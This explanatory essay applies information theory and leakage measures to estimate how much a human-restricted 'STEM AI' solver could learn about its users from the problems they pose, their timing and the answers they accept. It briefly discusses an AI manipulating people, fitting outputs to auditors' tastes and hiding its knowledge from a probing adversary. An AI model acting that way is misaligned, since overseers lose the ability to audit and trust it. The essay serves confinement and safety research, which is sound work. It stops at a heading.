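# How Much a Restricted AI Learns About People from the Problems They Pose and the Answers They Keep

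## An AI kept ignorant of people, and what still reaches it

Some proposals for safer AI restrict a system to a technical domain, such as mathematics, physics or engineering, and withhold information about people from it. The system receives formal problems and returns solutions. It does not need to know who its users are or how they think, and its designers would prefer that it not learn either.

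It is hard to keep an AI completely ignorant of people, because people choose its problems, then keep one answer and discard the rest. The problems also arrive in a particular order, at certain hours, and in greater numbers some weeks than others. These choices and patterns depend on what the people want and how their institution runs, so an AI that observes enough of them can in principle infer things about the people. Information theory measures how much it can learn in bits. Researchers in computer security, database privacy and cryptography have studied much the same problem for decades, mostly outside AI.

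### Why keep people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) made the case for AI systems kept ignorant of people. They use "human model" to mean anything in an AI system that represents people's preferences or thinking, such as an accurate predictor of whether people would approve of a described outcome. Much safety research builds human models on purpose, because human values are too complicated to write down directly, but Kumar and Garrabrant gave several reasons to be wary of this.

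Their first concern is auditing. Suppose a city wants an AI to design its mass transit system. The engineers test the AI on invented city data, and the designs look good. How much is that worth? If the AI has no model of people, a good-looking design is decent evidence of a good design, because the AI had only the engineering to go on. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval and let the trains suffer. The engineers are badly placed to notice, since their own judgement is the thing the AI has fitted. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a pupil who studies past exam papers and neglects the subject. (A weaker form of the problem survives even without human models, because engineers who discard the versions they catch out end up favouring versions that fool them.)

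Manipulation is the next worry. An AI that knows which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook can more easily hide its activities or talk people into things. Kumar and Garrabrant call human modelling "very close to human manipulation in design space", so that a small error in building one could produce the other. The two also look hard to tell apart, even for an inspector whose tools might show whether an AI is thinking about physics or people. It looks much harder to tell whether the AI is modelling people to help them or to deceive them.

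A third argument for keeping an AI ignorant of people concerns bugs. Designers who intend a system for one bounded task might mistakenly build one that pursues some objective without limit. It would be better for that objective to concern puzzles than human welfare, especially if the mistake also made the system minimize what it was meant to maximize. The very worst outcomes depend on information about people, so a system without it is less likely to reach them.

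Kumar and Garrabrant add two worries, both about simulating something human-like. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer. A system built to predict people might also develop agent-like parts with their own aims, though Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling raises that risk only slightly.

Kumar and Garrabrant do not present these arguments as decisive, and a little knowledge of people affects each one differently. The audit argument seems to weaken gradually as the AI learns about its judges' tastes. Manipulation probably requires much more knowledge. For example, an AI that has worked out when an institute's financial year ends is still far from having a psychological model of its director.

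Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, made this idea concrete in a proposal called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems from these fields. They would also use transparency tools, which examine what a neural network computes internally, to check that the model reasons about nothing outside its sandbox. Hubinger had in mind uses such as protein folding and nanotechnology. He also noted that a model that reasons only about its sandbox might still create another model that reasons about things outside it. People disagree about whether a system this ignorant could be useful enough to justify the trouble.

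Today's leading models learn from human text. OpenAI trained its model on more than 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words), including web pages and other human writing, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also lists public information from the internet among the training data. The question of how much a restricted AI can learn about people from its work therefore concerns systems built differently from these.

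### "At least a little"

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even for such systems, tasks that seem independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations". This is obvious for the transit system, since its passengers are human and any specification has to describe them somehow. In their subtler example, puzzle solving, a collection of abstract puzzles contains information about its designers, and more of it if they use the puzzles to encode problems that matter to them.

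That last case is the normal one for an AI used to solve formal problems. An organisation that pays for such a system translates its real problems into formal ones, submits them, and translates the answers back. The translation removes the names and units, but the choice of problem still shows that the organisation wanted this one solved rather than some other.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't quantify "a little", and the amount matters a lot. An AI that can tell only that its users like graph theory knows much less about them than one that can tell which drug they are developing and how close they are to finishing.

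### Three ways in

Measuring how much the restricted AI learns requires a model of who knows what. In this model, the *solver* is the restricted AI, and the *human side* is the people and institutions that pose its problems and judge its answers. The *secret* is whatever the human side wants the solver not to learn, such as a research agenda, the identity of a client, or the private standard by which a committee judges answers. Mathematically, the secret is a random variable, a quantity with a list of possible values and a probability for each, because the solver does not know which value is the true one.

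Information about the secret can reach the solver by three paths:

- which problems the human side poses;
- when it poses them, and in what order;
- which *verdicts* it gives, a verdict being an acceptance, a rejection or a choice among the solver's outputs.

The problems, together with their order and arrival times, make up the *query stream*. A verdict counts only if it reaches the solver or the training process that adjusts it, because otherwise the solver learns nothing from it. In the model, the human side judges only finished answers. Step-by-step comments on the solver's reasoning would probably reveal a good deal more about the people making them.

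The solver also has a state, meaning whatever persists in it from one problem to the next: working memory, stored notes, trained weights. Write *M*ᵢ for the state after the *i*-th problem, and *X*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ and *V*ᵢ for that problem, its arrival time and its verdict. Then

*M*ᵢ = *f*(*M*ᵢ₋₁, *X*ᵢ, *T*ᵢ, *V*ᵢ),

where *f* is the solver's rule for updating itself. If the designers fixed the starting state *M*₀ without any reference to the secret, and nothing else gets in, then whatever the state later contains about the secret came in through some problem, some arrival time or some verdict. The state matters because a hint too faint to use on its own can stay there until others join it.

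All three paths carry information in to the solver, but much of the worry about confining an AI concerns what it sends out, such as an answer that misleads the person who reads it. *Side-channels*, a short post by davidad, argues that the outward direction is much harder to control. Someone outside a computer can learn what it is doing by timing it, listening to it with a microphone or measuring its magnetic field, and fully suppressing such traces is very difficult. It is much harder for a program inside the computer to learn about the outside. If the machine correctly computes a deterministic function, the result cannot depend on the room, the year or the hardware, so the program can learn where it is only from its inputs and what it can infer from them.

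This requires a careful sandbox, with no clock, no network access, no source of randomness, and memory that corrects its own errors. Davidad does not think laboratories provide one by default. Readers of the post objected that rounding errors in a long sum can reveal how a processor divides up its work, and that stray bit flips let in a trace of the physical world. Davidad replied to the second objection that such flips are rare. Memory in large computing clusters has between 0.2 and 20 faults per billion device-hours, and training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults in a whole training run is therefore at most about 0.06, and a randomly flipped bit contains nothing useful about people. Unknown hardware flaws are harder to dismiss, and one commenter noted that a single exploitable flaw would be enough.

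Good engineering can close unintended channels, but even a perfect sandbox still lets in the problems and verdicts. Davidad's other condition is that the inputs should be just as likely in a universe where AI was built by octopus-like minds with a different chemistry. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition, but an institute's problems fail it almost by definition, because the institute poses them for its own reasons. Timing is a mixed case, because a solver without a clock sees the order in which problems arrive but not the hour.

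### Bits and entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured a choice among equally likely possibilities by the logarithm of their number. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so a choice between two possibilities is 1 bit, a choice among eight is 3 bits, and a choice among 1,024 is 10 bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, two punched cards hold twice as much information as one, as one would expect, even though the number of patterns two cards can show is the square of the number one card can show.

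Possibilities are seldom equally likely, and for the general case the measure is *entropy*, the average amount of information one gains on learning the answer. If the possible values have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

Suppose the solver's client works in energy with probability 1/2, in medicine with probability 1/4, and in shipping or mining with probability 1/8 each. Learning that the client is in energy gives 1 bit of information, because it rules out half the probability. Medicine gives 2 bits, and shipping or mining gives 3. The average, or entropy, is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. This is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the industry by asking about energy, then medicine, then shipping, and stopping once the answer is certain. The entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities,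 if the industries were equally likely, and zero if the solver already knew the industry.

### The institute

Suppose an institute's secret research agenda is one of 1,024 possibilities, all equally likely as far as the solver knows, so it has an entropy of 10 bits. This is far less information than a model of human psychology would contain, but it is easy to count.

The institute poses 1,000 problems over a working year of 50 weeks, an average of 20 a week, though the number in any one week can range from 0 to 40. Each problem belongs to one of 16 families, such as scheduling, graph colouring or fluid flow. The solver returns 8 candidate answers to each problem, and the institute accepts one or none. For every problem, the solver can observe the family, the hour of the week it arrived, and the verdict.

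The most information that such a year of traffic could contain on each path is the logarithm of the number of possibilities per problem, multiplied by 1,000.

| Path | What the solver observes | Possibilities per problem | Bits per problem | Bits per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | the family | 16 | 4 | 4,000 |
| Timing | the hour of the week | 168 | about 7.39 | about 7,390 |
| Verdict | one of 8 accepted, or none | 9 | about 3.17 | about 3,170 |
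| All three | | 24,192 | about 14.56 | about 14,560 |

The first line covers only the family, and the full text of a real problem would contain far more information. The timing line is too high because it lets each problem fall in any hour of its week, independently of the others, whereas problems arrive one after another. Counting the ways to place 1,000 problems in sequence over 8,400 hours gives fewer than 4,600 bits, even with the varying weekly numbers included. The larger figure is still a valid upper bound and is simpler to work with.

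More importantly, all of these are upper limits on the traffic, and they don't measure how much the traffic reveals about the agenda. Shannon made a similar distinction for the teletype. Each of its 32 symbols can carry at most 5 bits, but how much information actually passes depends on the source.

For the institute, the ceiling of 14,560 bits can be far above what the solver learns about the agenda. The agenda contains only 10 bits, so the solver can never learn more than that about it, however long it watches. But 14,560 bits is enough to spell out the agenda more than 1,400 times, so the ceiling alone doesn't protect it. How much the solver learns depends on how closely the traffic follows the agenda. If the institute chose each problem's family by rolling a sixteen-sided die, the families would carry their full 4,000 bits, but none of it would concern the agenda. If a careless clerk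 instead used the families of the first three problems as a filing code for the agenda, the 4,096 possible combinations would be more than enough to label 1,024 agendas, and a solver that knew the code would learn the entire agenda from those three problems. A real institute lies somewhere between these two cases. Any single problem is probably closer to the random case, but the solver gets a thousand problems, so small disclosures could add up.

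## How leakage is measured in bits

The institute that rolls dice and the one with the filing code are extremes. Placing a real institute between them requires a measure of how much an observation reveals about the secret. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, supplies such measures. It is an alternative to noninterference, a stricter standard under which nothing an outsider sees may depend on the secret. Hardly any useful system meets that standard. As Américo, Alvim and McIver note in *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (2018), a password checker has to reveal whether the password was right, and an election result always rules out some combinations of votes (a unanimous result reveals everyone's). A real institute can't meet it either, because it chooses its problems based on its agenda.

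### A channel with three secrets

A *channel* is a rule that gives the probability of each observation for each value of the secret. Its table form is called a *channel matrix*, which has a row for each possible secret and a column for each possible observation. Each row sums to 1.

To keep the table small, suppose for a moment that the institute has only three possible agendas and poses problems from only three families.

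| Agenda | Scheduling | Graph colouring | Fluid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grids | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Drug design | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shipping | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The solver also has a *prior*, its probabilities for the agendas before it sees anything. Suppose these are 1/2 for power grids and 1/4 each for drug design and shipping. When a scheduling problem arrives, the solver multiplies each prior probability by the matching entry in the scheduling column, which gives 1/4 for power grids and 1/16 for each of the others. These add up to 3/8, so the solver divides each by 3/8 to make them sum to 1. The result is the *posterior*, the solver's probabilities after the observation. The other two columns work the same way.

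| Observation | Chance of seeing it | Power grids | Drug design | Shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Scheduling | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Graph colouring | 5/16 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 |
| Fluid flow | 5/16 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

This calculation assumes that the solver knows the channel matrix. This standard assumption is pessimistic, because a solver that has to work out the institute's habits as it goes will learn less from each problem.

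*Mutual information* is the average drop in entropy from prior to posterior. If *X* is the secret and *Y* the observation,

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*),

where *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the entropy that remains on average once the solver has seen *Y*. In the example the entropy starts at 1.5 bits. It falls to about 1.25 after a scheduling problem, but rises to about 1.52 after either of the others, because they cost power grids its clear lead. The weighted average is about 1.42, so the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. A single observation can leave the solver less certain than before, but entropy never rises on average.

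### Smith's two programs

Mutual information was the consensus measure of leakage when computer scientist Geoffrey Smith objected to it in 2009. *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of Aarhus University lecture slides, reproduces his argument. Smith considered two programs that each take a secret number, with every value equally likely, and print output that an outsider can read. For a 64-bit number, the all-or-nothing program prints the whole secret if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise prints 1. The last-bits program always prints the last nine bits.

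| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret in one try |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | about 8.17 bits | about 1 in 8 |
| Last-bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵, or about 1 in 36 quadrillion |

The last-bits program leaks slightly more as measured by mutual information, but anyone who wants to keep the number secret would much prefer it, because the all-or-nothing program reveals the whole number one time in eight. Mutual information obscures that risk by averaging the revealing run with the seven harmless ones. The average number of guesses an outsider would need can also mislead, because it can be very large even when the first guess has a good chance of being right.

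An institute that judges leaks by mutual information alone could make the same mistake. If its full list has 1,024 equally likely agendas, and a clerk leaves the project's name in one problem file out of eight while the other files reveal nothing, then one file carries 1.25 bits of mutual information about the agenda. At a second institute, every file shows which of four departments sent it, and each department has 256 possible agendas. One file there carries more, 2 bits, but someone who reads it can guess the agenda only one time in 256, compared with about one time in eight at the first institute.

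Smith proposed measuring the chance of a correct guess directly. The *vulnerability* of a secret is the probability of its likeliest value, which is the best anyone can do in one try:

*V*(*X*) = maxₓ *p*(*x*).

After an observation the best guess may change, and the average chance of success becomes

*V*(*X*|*Y*) = Σ_*y* maxₓ *p*(*x*) *p*(*y*|*x*).

*Min-entropy leakage* is the logarithm of the factor by which the chance has grown:

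*L* = log₂ [*V*(*X*|*Y*) / *V*(*X*)].

This measure is named after min-entropy, which is log₂ of 1/*V*. By this measure, the all-or-nothing program leaks about 61 bits, while the last-bits program still leaks 9. The forgetful clerk leaks about 7 bits per file, and the tidier institute leaks 2.

Min-entropy leakage also fails to capture some differences in risk. Smith compared the all-or-nothing program with one that always prints everything except the secret's last three bits. Both leak about 61 bits. An outsider with eight tries is certain to find the secret from the second program's output, but has only about a one-in-eight chance with the all-or-nothing program.

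In the three-agenda example, the min-entropy leakage is zero. Power grids is the best guess beforehand, with a chance of 1/2, and no single problem makes another agenda more likely, though a graph-colouring problem makes drug design equally likely and a fluid-flow problem does the same for shipping. The solver still learns something from a graph-colouring problem, because a second one would make drug design the best guess. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) makes a similar distinction in its preliminaries, treating mutual information as appropriate for many uses of a channel and min-entropy leakage as appropriate for one or a few.

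### A ceiling that holds for any prior

Both measures depend, sometimes drastically, on what the observer believed beforehand. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives the example of a 64-bit password check. If all passwords are equally likely, one check leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits. The same check leaks one bit if the observer already thinks the password it tries has an even chance of being right.

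A channel's *capacity* is the most it can leak under any prior. For min-entropy leakage this is the *min-capacity*, which has a simple formula:

log₂ Σ_*y* maxₓ *p*(*y*|*x*).

The min-capacity is the logarithm of the sum of the largest entries in each column of the channel matrix. In the three-agenda example, the largest entry in each of the three columns is 1/2, so the min-capacity is log₂ 1.5, or about 0.58 bits. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) recall in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that a channel always reaches this maximum when all secrets are equally likely. Mutual information can't exceed the min-capacity under any prior.

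No entry in the matrix is larger than 1, so the sum is at most the number of columns. Leakage is therefore at most the logarithm of the number of possible observations. The same bound follows without the matrix. An observer who might see *n* different things has at most *n* different guesses, one for each. Each guess is right with probability at most *V*(*X*), so the chance that one of them is right is at most *n* times *V*(*X*). Observing therefore multiplies the chance of success by at most *n*, so it leaks at most log₂ *n* bits.

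The family of one problem can therefore leak at most 4 bits about the institute's agenda, whatever the solver believed beforehand. The family, hour and verdict together can leak at most the agenda's 10 bits, which is the tighter limit here because the column maxima also can't add up to more than the number of rows.

### If the solver wants something other than the exact secret

A solver might do a good deal of harm without ever identifying the agenda exactly. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits, for example, requires only that the AI get a fair idea of what its judges like. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, introduced *g-leakage* for such cases. It uses a gain function *g*(*w*, *x*), which states how much an observer gains from guess *w* when the secret is *x*. An exact guess might earn 1 and a near miss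 0.7, or any guess might earn 1 if it gets one chosen property of the secret right. Vulnerability then becomes the best expected gain,

*V*_*g*(*X*) = max_*w* Σₓ *p*(*x*) *g*(*w*, *x*),

and g-leakage is again the logarithm of the ratio between its values after and before the observation. If the solver in the three-agenda example may name two agendas and gains 1 when either is right, its chance rises from 3/4 to 13/16. That is a leakage of about 0.12 bits, where the one-guess measure gave zero.

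The ratio can hide how serious a leak is. Alvim and colleagues (2014) describe a list of 1,000 users, each with a random ten-bit password, and a program that reveals one user's password. For an outsider who wants the whole list, the chance of guessing correctly rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless. For one who wants any single user's password, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty. Both chances grow by a factor of 1,024, so the leak counts as 10 bits in both cases. Alvim and colleagues therefore also study the difference between the chances before and after the leak, which is negligible for the whole list and nearly 1 for a single password.

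Min-capacity is an upper limit on g-leakage for every prior and every gain function with values between 0 and 1, so there is no need to specify in advance what a solver might gain from knowing. The limit also covers facts that correlate with the agenda, such as who funds the institute. However strong the correlation, what the traffic reveals about those facts through the agenda can't exceed min-capacity.

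*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) assumes that the observer wants to guess some function of the secret, possibly with some randomness added, and that the designer doesn't know which function. It defines *maximal leakage* as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing any such function. Maximal leakage equals min-capacity if every secret in the matrix has a nonzero probability. It stays the same if the observer chooses what to guess after seeing the observation, or gets several tries.

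The three-agenda example shows why this can be much larger than leakage about the agenda. Suppose the power-grid agenda includes two equally likely projects, and the solver wants to identify the project. There are then four possibilities, each with a chance of 1/4. One observation raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 3/8, a factor of 1.5, but leaves the chance of guessing the agenda unchanged.

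The measures therefore suit different worries about the solver.

| Measure | Worry it suits | Bits in the three-agenda example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | The solver slowly builds up a picture over many problems | 0.08 |
| Min-entropy leakage | The solver names the agenda outright | 0 |
| g-leakage (two guesses allowed) | The solver gets close enough to be a nuisance | 0.12 |
| Maximal leakage | The solver learns something nobody thought to protect | 0.58 |

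*An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a basic insight of the field that no single measure fits every situation. For a solver kept ignorant of people, maximal leakage is probably the safest default, because the designers can't list everything about themselves that might turn out to be useful. Its drawback is that it gives a larger number, which is sometimes discouraging.

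### Why further processing adds nothing

All these measures obey the *data-processing inequality*. If an observer sees *Y* and computes *Z* from it, with no other access to the secret *X*, then *Z* reveals no more about *X* than *Y* did. For mutual information,

*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*).

Processing an observation amounts to multiplying its channel matrix by a second matrix, which gives the probability of each result for each observation. Américo and colleagues describe a theorem that one channel never leaks more than another, under any prior and any gain function, if and only if it is equivalent to the other channel followed by some processing.

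If a solver's starting state is independent of the secret, its later state can contain no more information about the secret than the query stream and verdicts did. We can therefore bound the leakage from those inputs alone, without understanding how the network works.

The institute can also use the inequality in its favour by processing problems before the solver sees them. If a filter in the three-agenda example replaced both graph colouring and fluid flow with "other", the column maxima would be 1/2 and 3/4, and maximal leakage would fall from 0.58 to about 0.32 bits. A bad filter might not reduce leakage, but it couldn't increase it unless it had its own access to the secret.

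The inequality doesn't account for limits on an observer's computing power. An intercepted message in a breakable cipher may contain all the information about the plans inside, but an observer who can't break the cipher can't use it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a measure that counts only the information a limited observer can use. By that measure, computation can create information, for example by decrypting the message. So a stronger solver may learn more from the same thousand problems than a weaker one. The Shannon limit still applies to both, but a test showing that a weak solver learned little is poor evidence of how much a strong one would learn.

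### There is only one human side

The discussion so far assumes a known channel matrix. In practice, someone has to fill in a row for every possible human side, giving the probability that it would pose each problem, and most of the measures also need a prior over the rows. These probabilities can't be estimated by repeated trials, because only one human side exists and it lives through each year once.

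In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano asks whether hiding information about people from an AI would prevent it from learning to say what people would say when it should answer honestly. Christiano was doubtful, partly because anything people have made gives some clue to how they think, so some leakage seemed inevitable. A reader suggested designs that forget whatever they learn about a given subject, and linked to *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI*, which defines a secret-keeping AI as one whose actions have zero mutual information with the secret.

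Christiano replied that mutual information requires a random variable. A password can be one, because an experimenter can draw a new password and run everything again, but nobody can "deploy the entire training process many times in different worlds where humans are different". The obvious substitute is an adversary, a second model trained to extract facts about people from the AI's internal states. But the adversary may learn those facts for itself, so its success wouldn't show that the AI had learned them. If the designers limit the adversary's training to prevent this, the AI may be able to hide what it knows from the adversary.

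Leakage is much easier to measure in the opposite direction, where people query an AI and the AI leaks, because a language model will answer the same question as many times as researchers like. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measures the bits leaked per query as the mutual information between a model's reply and the property a questioner wants to learn. The minimum number of queries is then log₂(1/*ε*) divided by the bits leaked per query, where *ε* is the tolerated chance of failure. In tests on seven language models, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query, but only when questioners adapted each query to earlier replies. A solver doesn't choose its problems, so it may well need more of them than the formula suggests.

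One partial remedy on the human side is to choose a secret narrow enough to have a believable list of alternatives. The institute can list 1,024 agendas it might have had, give each a probability, and ask its staff which problems they would pose under each. The resulting figure is only as accurate as the list and the staff's guesses. The method doesn't work for "how people think", because no such list exists.

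Another option is to drop the prior and use capacity. The institute would still need the rows of the matrix. It could count possible observations instead, but for a single problem that count already exceeds the agenda's 10 bits. *Computing Maximal Per-Record Leakage and Leakage-Distortion Functions for Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) offers a compromise by taking the worst case only over observers with limited prior knowledge.

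The third remedy is to train a model to guess secrets from observations, using many generated pairs of the two, and convert its success rate into bits. *F-BLEAU* (2019) does this for min-entropy leakage, and *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli, 2020) does it for g-leakage. Trained guessers can detect patterns that people overlook. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that trained guessers picked up leakage that a judge reading the text mostly missed, though training them took many sampled secrets. A guesser that works from the query stream also avoids part of Christiano's problem, because the solver can't hide anything in problems it didn't write. But a guesser's failure doesn't rule out leakage, since a different guesser might succeed.

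The examples would have to come from a great many simulated institutes. Issa and colleagues showed that the number of examples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows with the number of possible observations and with the rarity of the rarest secret. With the institute's 24,192 possible observations per problem and 1,024 equally likely agendas, their lower bound is roughly two million examples, ignoring a constant factor, just to estimate the leakage from one problem. The real institute poses 1,000 problems a year, all under the same agenda.

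## How small leaks add up over many interactions

Because the institute's problems share an agenda, the solver can combine whatever each one reveals. Write *Y*₁, *Y*₂, …, *Y*ₙ for its observations. The agenda starts with entropy *H*(*X*), which falls on average to *H*(*X*|*Y*₁) after the first observation, to *H*(*X*|*Y*₁,*Y*₂) after the second, and so on. Each drop is what one observation adds to all the earlier ones. When we add up the drops, the entropies in between cancel, which leaves

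*I*(*X*;*Y*₁,…,*Y*ₙ) = *I*(*X*;*Y*₁) + *I*(*X*;*Y*₂|*Y*₁) + … + *I*(*X*;*Y*ₙ|*Y*₁,…,*Y*ₙ₋₁).

This is the *chain rule*, and it holds however the observations are related. In the three-agenda example, if the institute draws each problem independently, the first leaks about 0.079 bits and the second adds about 0.075, slightly less because the first has already revealed some of the same information.

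### When single leaks can simply be summed

The terms of the chain rule are hard to calculate, because each depends on everything that came before. It would be much easier to measure the leakage of each problem separately and add up the results. Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016), in *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, show that this gives a valid upper bound if the observations are *conditionally independent*, meaning that for any given agenda, one observation has no influence on another. In that case

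*I*(*X*;*Y*₁,*Y*₂) = *I*(*X*;*Y*₁) + *I*(*X*;*Y*₂) − *I*(*Y*₁;*Y*₂).

The last term is the overlap between the two observations, about 0.005 bits in the example. It can't be negative, so simply adding the two leaks never underestimates the total. Adding min-capacities also gives a valid upper bound.

The min-entropy leakage from several problems together can exceed the sum of their separate leakages. In the three-agenda example, a single problem leaks zero by this measure, but two together raise the chance of a correct guess from 1/2 to 9/16, a leakage of 0.17 bits. An engineer who tested the problems one at a time would judge each one harmless. Kawamoto and colleagues restore the bound by adding a correction for each observation after the first, equal to the logarithm of the most likely secret's probability divided by the least likely secret's. In this example the correction is 1 bit, so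 the bound holds but is well above the actual leakage. The correction is zero when all secrets are equally likely.

If problems aren't conditionally independent given the agenda, even the mutual information between the agenda and the whole set of problems can exceed the sum of the values for each problem alone. Suppose an institute with two equally likely agendas tosses a coin to choose between scheduling and graph colouring for its first problem. Its second problem comes from the same family under one agenda and from the other family under the other agenda. Neither problem alone reveals anything about the agenda, but the two together identify it, revealing one bit. Real problems do depend on earlier ones, for example when a failed schedule leads to a revised one, so an institute can't assume conditional independence.

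### A fixed secret under repeated observation

Adding up the leakage from each problem can also give a total that is far too high. If every problem leaks the same small amount, the sum grows forever, while the true leakage stops at what the agenda contains. *Strong Asymptotic Composition Theorems for Mutual Information Measures* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2022) derives how the true leakage approaches its limit when a secret stays fixed and each observation carries independent noise from the same known channel. Mutual information rises to the secret's entropy, and maximal leakage rises to the logarithm of the number of possible secrets. Both belong to a family of measures called Sibson information. For all the members studied, which range from mutual information to maximal leakage, the remaining gap shrinks exponentially at the same rate. *The Asymptotic Behaviour of Information Leakage Metrics*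 (Taylor, Vippathalla and Coon, 2024) extends this result to a broad class of measures that includes g-leakage.

These limits assume that every secret has a different row in the channel matrix. If two agendas produce exactly the same mix of problems, the solver can't tell them apart, however many problems it sees. Boreale, Pampaloni and Paolini (2014), in *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks*, therefore group secrets with identical rows. After enough observations, an observer is almost certain of the group, and its best guess at the secret is the group's most likely member. If the institute's 1,024 agendas came in 512 indistinguishable pairs, the solver would eventually learn 9 bits and have an even chance of naming the right agenda.

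The exponential law describes averages, and in a particular run a new observation can leave the observer less certain than before. Taylor and colleagues describe a survey that asks people whether they have a criminal record and flips each published answer with probability 1/6. Half the participants have a record. Someone who sees one "no" can be fairly confident that the participant has none, but if a second answer, randomized independently, is "yes", the odds are even again.

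The rate of convergence depends on the *Chernoff information* between two rows *p* and *q*,

*C*(*p*,*q*) = −min log₂ Σ_*y* *p*(*y*)^λ *q*(*y*)^(1−λ),

where the minimum is over λ between 0 and 1. It is zero when the rows are identical and infinite when they have no possible observation in common. With more than two secrets, the closest pair of distinct rows sets the rate.

### Two agendas and a thousand problems

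Suppose the institute has only two possible agendas, equally likely, and the solver sees only whether each problem is about scheduling. Under the power-grid agenda the probability is 0.6, and under the drug-design agenda it is 0.4. One problem then leaks at most 0.029 bits of mutual information, whatever the solver believed beforehand. (Its maximal leakage is larger, log₂ 1.2 or about 0.263 bits.)

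The sum in the Chernoff formula is smallest at λ = 1/2, where it equals 2√(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.9798. The Chernoff information is therefore about 0.0294 bits, and the solver's chance of guessing wrong after *n* problems is at most ½ × 0.9798ⁿ. Its best strategy is to count the scheduling problems and guess power grids if they make up more than half of the total.

| Problems | Sum of single leaks, in bits | Bound on the chance of a wrong guess | Actual chance of a wrong guess |
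|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.029 | 49% | 40% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 41% | 27% |
| 100 | 2.9 | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 29 | about 1 in 1.5 billion | about 1 in 12 billion |

The solver is still guessing after ten problems but is practically certain after a year. It helps the institute little if the solver has to choose among all 1,024 agendas instead of just these two. If every pair were at least as far apart as these two, the solver's chance of naming the wrong agenda after 1,000 problems would still be below one in a million.

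An observer may do much better than the error bound guarantees, so someone trying to keep a secret can't use the bound to work out how many observations are safe. Boreale and colleagues applied a similar bound to a component of the DES cipher, for an observer who sees how many bits of each output are ones. Under that bound, the chance of a wrong guess at the key was below 4.5% after about 170,000 observations. In their software simulations, 1,000 observations were enough to guess the key correctly 99% of the time.

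However, the calculation assumes that the institute draws each problem independently. If its problems came in runs of ten from the same family, 1,000 problems would give the solver only as much information as 100 independent ones. The solver's error would then be 2.2%, which is still low enough to be a concern.

The limit can also be irrelevant in practice, so anyone assessing a leak needs to know the rate as well. With probabilities of 0.501 and 0.499, the solver would eventually learn the agenda, but reducing its error to 1% would take more than a million problems, or over a thousand years at the institute's pace. Boreale and colleagues point out that a tiny change in one row can abruptly change the limiting leakage by making two previously indistinguishable secrets distinguishable.

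### When order carries nothing

In the two-agenda example, the solver needs only a tally of the problems. The same is true whenever the institute draws each problem independently from a fixed mix, because the order of the problems then doesn't affect how likely they are under any agenda. So the number of distinguishable observations is the number of possible tallies, which is far smaller than the number of sequences.

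Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, bounded how much an attacker can learn by timing a cryptographic system. Boreale and colleagues describe their bound in terms of tallies. If there are *m* kinds of observation, *n* of them leak at most the logarithm of

(*n* + *m* − 1)! / [*n*! (*m* − 1)!].

For the institute, *n* is 1,000 problems and *m* is 16 families, so the ceiling is about 109 bits, compared with 4,000 bits when counting sequences. A second year of problems would add only about 15 bits to the new ceiling, compared with another 4,000 for the earlier one. The new ceiling grows slowly because the number of tallies grows roughly as a power of *n*, so its logarithm grows only as log *n*.

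This does little to protect the 10-bit agenda, because the ceiling is below 10 bits only for the first three problems. Those allow 816 tallies, too few for the careless clerk's filing code to label all 1,024 agendas, but a fourth problem would allow enough.

The bound is more useful for larger secrets. A solver that sees only the families can't learn more than 109 bits a year about the people who run the institute. This limit assumes that the order of the problems reveals nothing about those people either, which the institute could ensure by shuffling the problems before sending them. If a hard week tends to produce a run of easy problems, for example, the unshuffled sequence contains information that the tally lacks.

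### Agendas that change

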